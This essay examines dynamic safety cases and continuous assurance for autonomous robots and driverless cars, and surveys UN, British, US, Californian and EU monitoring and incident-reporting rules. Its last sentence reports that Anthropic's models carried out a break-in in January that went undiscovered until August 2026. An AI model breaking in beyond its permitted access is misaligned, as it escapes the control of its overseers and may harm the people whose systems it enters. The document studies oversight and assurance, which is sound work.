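Engineers have traditionally written a safety case to get a system approved and then left it unchanged. The reasoning is that if operation makes it necessary to update the argument, it was invalid to begin with, according to *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), slides from a talk on work at NASA's Ames Research Center.

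That is correct if vans had always parked across the ramp, because the company then approved a bad argument and should ask how its team missed the vans. But if the city moved a loading bay there six months after approval, the argument was sound when the company wrote it and became unsound later, as Lehman warned could happen. Burton and colleagues likewise expect engineers to keep amending an autonomous system's specification after its release.

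Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a safety case that changes with the evidence. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers identify where the argument is least certain, such as the clear ramp.
2. They monitor measurements that bear on those points.
3. They analyse whether the measurements have weakened or strengthened the argument.
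4. They respond according to rules they wrote beforehand.

A rule might remove every part of the argument that depends on a refuted assumption, or require an engineer to re-examine evidence once confidence in it falls below a limit. For the robots, a rule could suspend crossings on any street with two blocked ramps until an engineer has reviewed the claim.

*Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines this idea with modular safety cases, which divide the argument into connected parts. The division limits how far a change in one part affects the others, provided the engineers have recorded the connections correctly.

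### The continuous assurance framework

The most detailed recent proposal is *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, November 2025). It cites a finding that people now maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with many errors. The proposed framework covers design, operation and later changes to the system, and it links each claim to the relevant evidence and runtime monitors.

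A claim can be reopened when a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, a confidence score falls below a limit such as 0.95, or engineers change the system. Engineers then collect the logs, incident reports and software changes, and sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They decide which to repair first based on each claim's importance to safety and the cost of new evidence. Each repair may need a new proof, a simulation or human review.

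Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and must keep out of forbidden zones. Suppose it has a 1% chance of straying into one on each of four moves. Its chance of completing the patrol without doing so is

0.99⁴ ≈ 96.1%

which supports a claim of at least 95%. If the patrol records then show that the chance of straying is 2% per move, the result falls to 92.2% and the claim fails. The team wrote a program that repeats calculations of this kind whenever engineers save a new list of properties to check, and then rewrites the matching part of the safety case.

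Automation can preserve a mistake as well as save work. One claim in the paper is that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode, but the formula listed for that claim requires only that the robot is in cautious mode during warning-level radiation at least once per patrol. A robot that ignored nine warnings and obeyed the tenth could satisfy it. Another check in the paper covers the robot's speed after every radiation reading, so the design may well be sound. Still, the program would keep presenting the weaker result as evidence for the stronger claim until a person compared the formula with the claim.

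The framework assigns low-impact claims to automatic tools and high-stakes claims to people. It is less clear about who may stop the robot. Reopening a claim changes a document, but the robot can continue its patrol. A company that adopts the framework should therefore decide in advance which open claims require ending a patrol. Otherwise the robot could keep patrolling for months with an important claim still open because the evidence to close it is expensive.

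So far, researchers have demonstrated little of this on real systems. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design stage, on an invented scenario, and added the links to future monitors by hand. The 2023 NASA work was still in progress. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which tries the idea on robots that work beside people, describes practical applications as scarce. Herd and Heinemann ran their confidence updates in a driving simulator. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues) recommended that specifications change with the evidence from operation and carry version numbers, as software does. It still listed certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem.

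Companies already make such revisions by hand. Waymo, for example, replaced a failed assumption with a more cautious one when it introduced its flood restrictions. A dynamic safety case would make these revisions more systematic.

### Does monitoring excuse early release?

Researchers who agree that design-time checks are insufficient still disagree about what should follow. In their earlier paper on specification, Abeywickrama and colleagues object that existing standards assume engineers can state all the requirements before a system enters service. That assumption does not suit a drone that learns to fly in new winds, or a swarm of robots whose behaviour emerges as they interact. The researchers call for certification that continues while the system runs, and they think the present standards keep promising machines out of service.

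Sifakis and Harel describe the same move from correctness at design time to assurance at runtime, but with more reservations. They accept that engineers cannot prepare a separate defence for every hazard, and cite an analysis that found 176 types of hazard for driverless cars. They also doubt that people will be able to have as much confidence in autonomous systems as they have in airliners, where the failure rate is about one in a billion flight hours. But they would let companies certify their own products only as a "temporary stopgap", and they warn against giving in to economic pressure and handing decisions to machines without rigorous guarantees.

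This warning is justified, because a company that can promise to correct whatever its monitors find has less reason to look for faults before release. The continuous assurance framework has a label for claims whose evidence will come later, from operation. Labelling these claims is more honest than pretending that the evidence exists, but passers-by will help to test them without having agreed to do so.

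One counterargument is that some evidence cannot be gathered before release. No company will drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles on test tracks. If the cars are safer than human drivers, waiting for proof also means more people die.

I think this reply justifies a small release much better than a large one.

Suppose a defect injures one person per million miles, and the company recognises it after three injuries and then takes 30 days to correct it. Each car drives 200 miles a day.

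| Fleet | Time to recognise the defect | Injuries by then | Further injuries before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars | 150 days | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 cars | 1.5 days | 3 | 60 |

The large fleet reveals the defect a hundred times as fast, but it injures far more people while the engineers work on it. If the company pauses all its cars as soon as it recognises the defect, the last column falls to zero for both fleets. Monitoring is therefore a good argument for a large release only if the company is able and willing to pause the cars. A regulator could reasonably let a company postpone the evidence for a claim if the company states beforehand what observation would refute the claim and which cars it would then stop.

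### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first international rules on fully driverless cars, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, probably including EU members and Japan, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to put into their own law.

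The binding text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

A manufacturer will have to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This approach suits an open context, which no fixed list of tests can cover. It also depends heavily on officials' ability to find weaknesses in a safety case written by the company seeking approval.

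Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must monitor their performance continuously (UN News, 2026). It must also report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Draft guidance provides report forms and thresholds for critical occurrences (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Those thresholds will determine whether a company has to report a car that enters a closed lane and hurts nobody.

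The authority that approved a car can withdraw its approval, but the car may be driving in another country. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland's representative asked whether a provision on the powers of approval authorities also covered countries that receive cars approved elsewhere. The British representative answered that it covered only the authority that grants the approval. Receiving countries may have other powers. For example, the European Union's approval rule for driverless vehicles leaves member states free to regulate how safely those vehicles operate in traffic.

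The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance among the subjects the original texts do not address. This is a large omission, given how much Waymo's cars depended on remote helpers during the San Francisco power cut. On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

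### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, that of a careful and competent human driver. It requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and to publish reports. The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. It can be a crime for a company to hide safety information or give false information, which is important because companies will supply most of the data.

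The Act leaves detailed reporting duties, including deadlines, to later regulations. In 2025 the government announced that it planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for driverless systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, although NHTSA (2026) had asked for public comments on the UN template. Companies named in a standing order from NHTSA must report certain crashes if the driving system was on at the time of the crash or within the previous 30 seconds. Reports of the most severe crashes are due within five days and the rest monthly. NHTSA can also investigate a defect and seek a recall.

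The order would not have covered Waymo's 11 entries into closed lanes in autumn 2026, because none led to a crash. Crash reports are lagging indicators, so regulators who receive only these reports miss most of the early warnings.

California has more direct control, because a company needs the state's permission to operate. Its rules for driverless testing have required companies to monitor each car and its communication link continuously, and to report collisions within 10 days. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the state information that the company does not control. The DMV can suspend a permit at once if the cars endanger the public, or restrict part of a service, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November. The California Public Utilities Commission can separately suspend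 permission to carry passengers.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law. Its strictest duties apply to other "high-risk" systems, such as AI that selects job applicants or helps to run an electricity grid. The supplier of such a system must write a monitoring plan and collect performance data throughout the system's life. If the system does not comply with the Act, the supplier must correct it, disable it or take it off the market. An organisation using the system must suspend its use if it may present a risk, and national authorities can order its withdrawal.

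An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The reporting deadlines in these laws differ considerably:

| Event | Deadline | Rule |
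|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply |
| One of the most severe crashes | 5 days | US federal order |
| Death | 10 days | EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply |
| Collision during driverless testing | 10 days | California's testing rules |
| Other serious incident | 15 days | EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply |
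| Less severe crash of a driverless car | Monthly | US federal order |

Even five days is 160 times as long as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading. These reports can help regulators find a pattern or order a recall, but only the company can respond quickly enough to stop a failure like that.

The federal order's five-day reporting period also starts only when the company receives notice of the crash, and the AI Act's deadlines depend on when the supplier becomes aware of the incident. A company that monitors poorly therefore has more time to report. Anthropic did not find its models' January break-in until August 2026, so under a five-day rule that starts at discovery, its report would have been due about seven months after the event.
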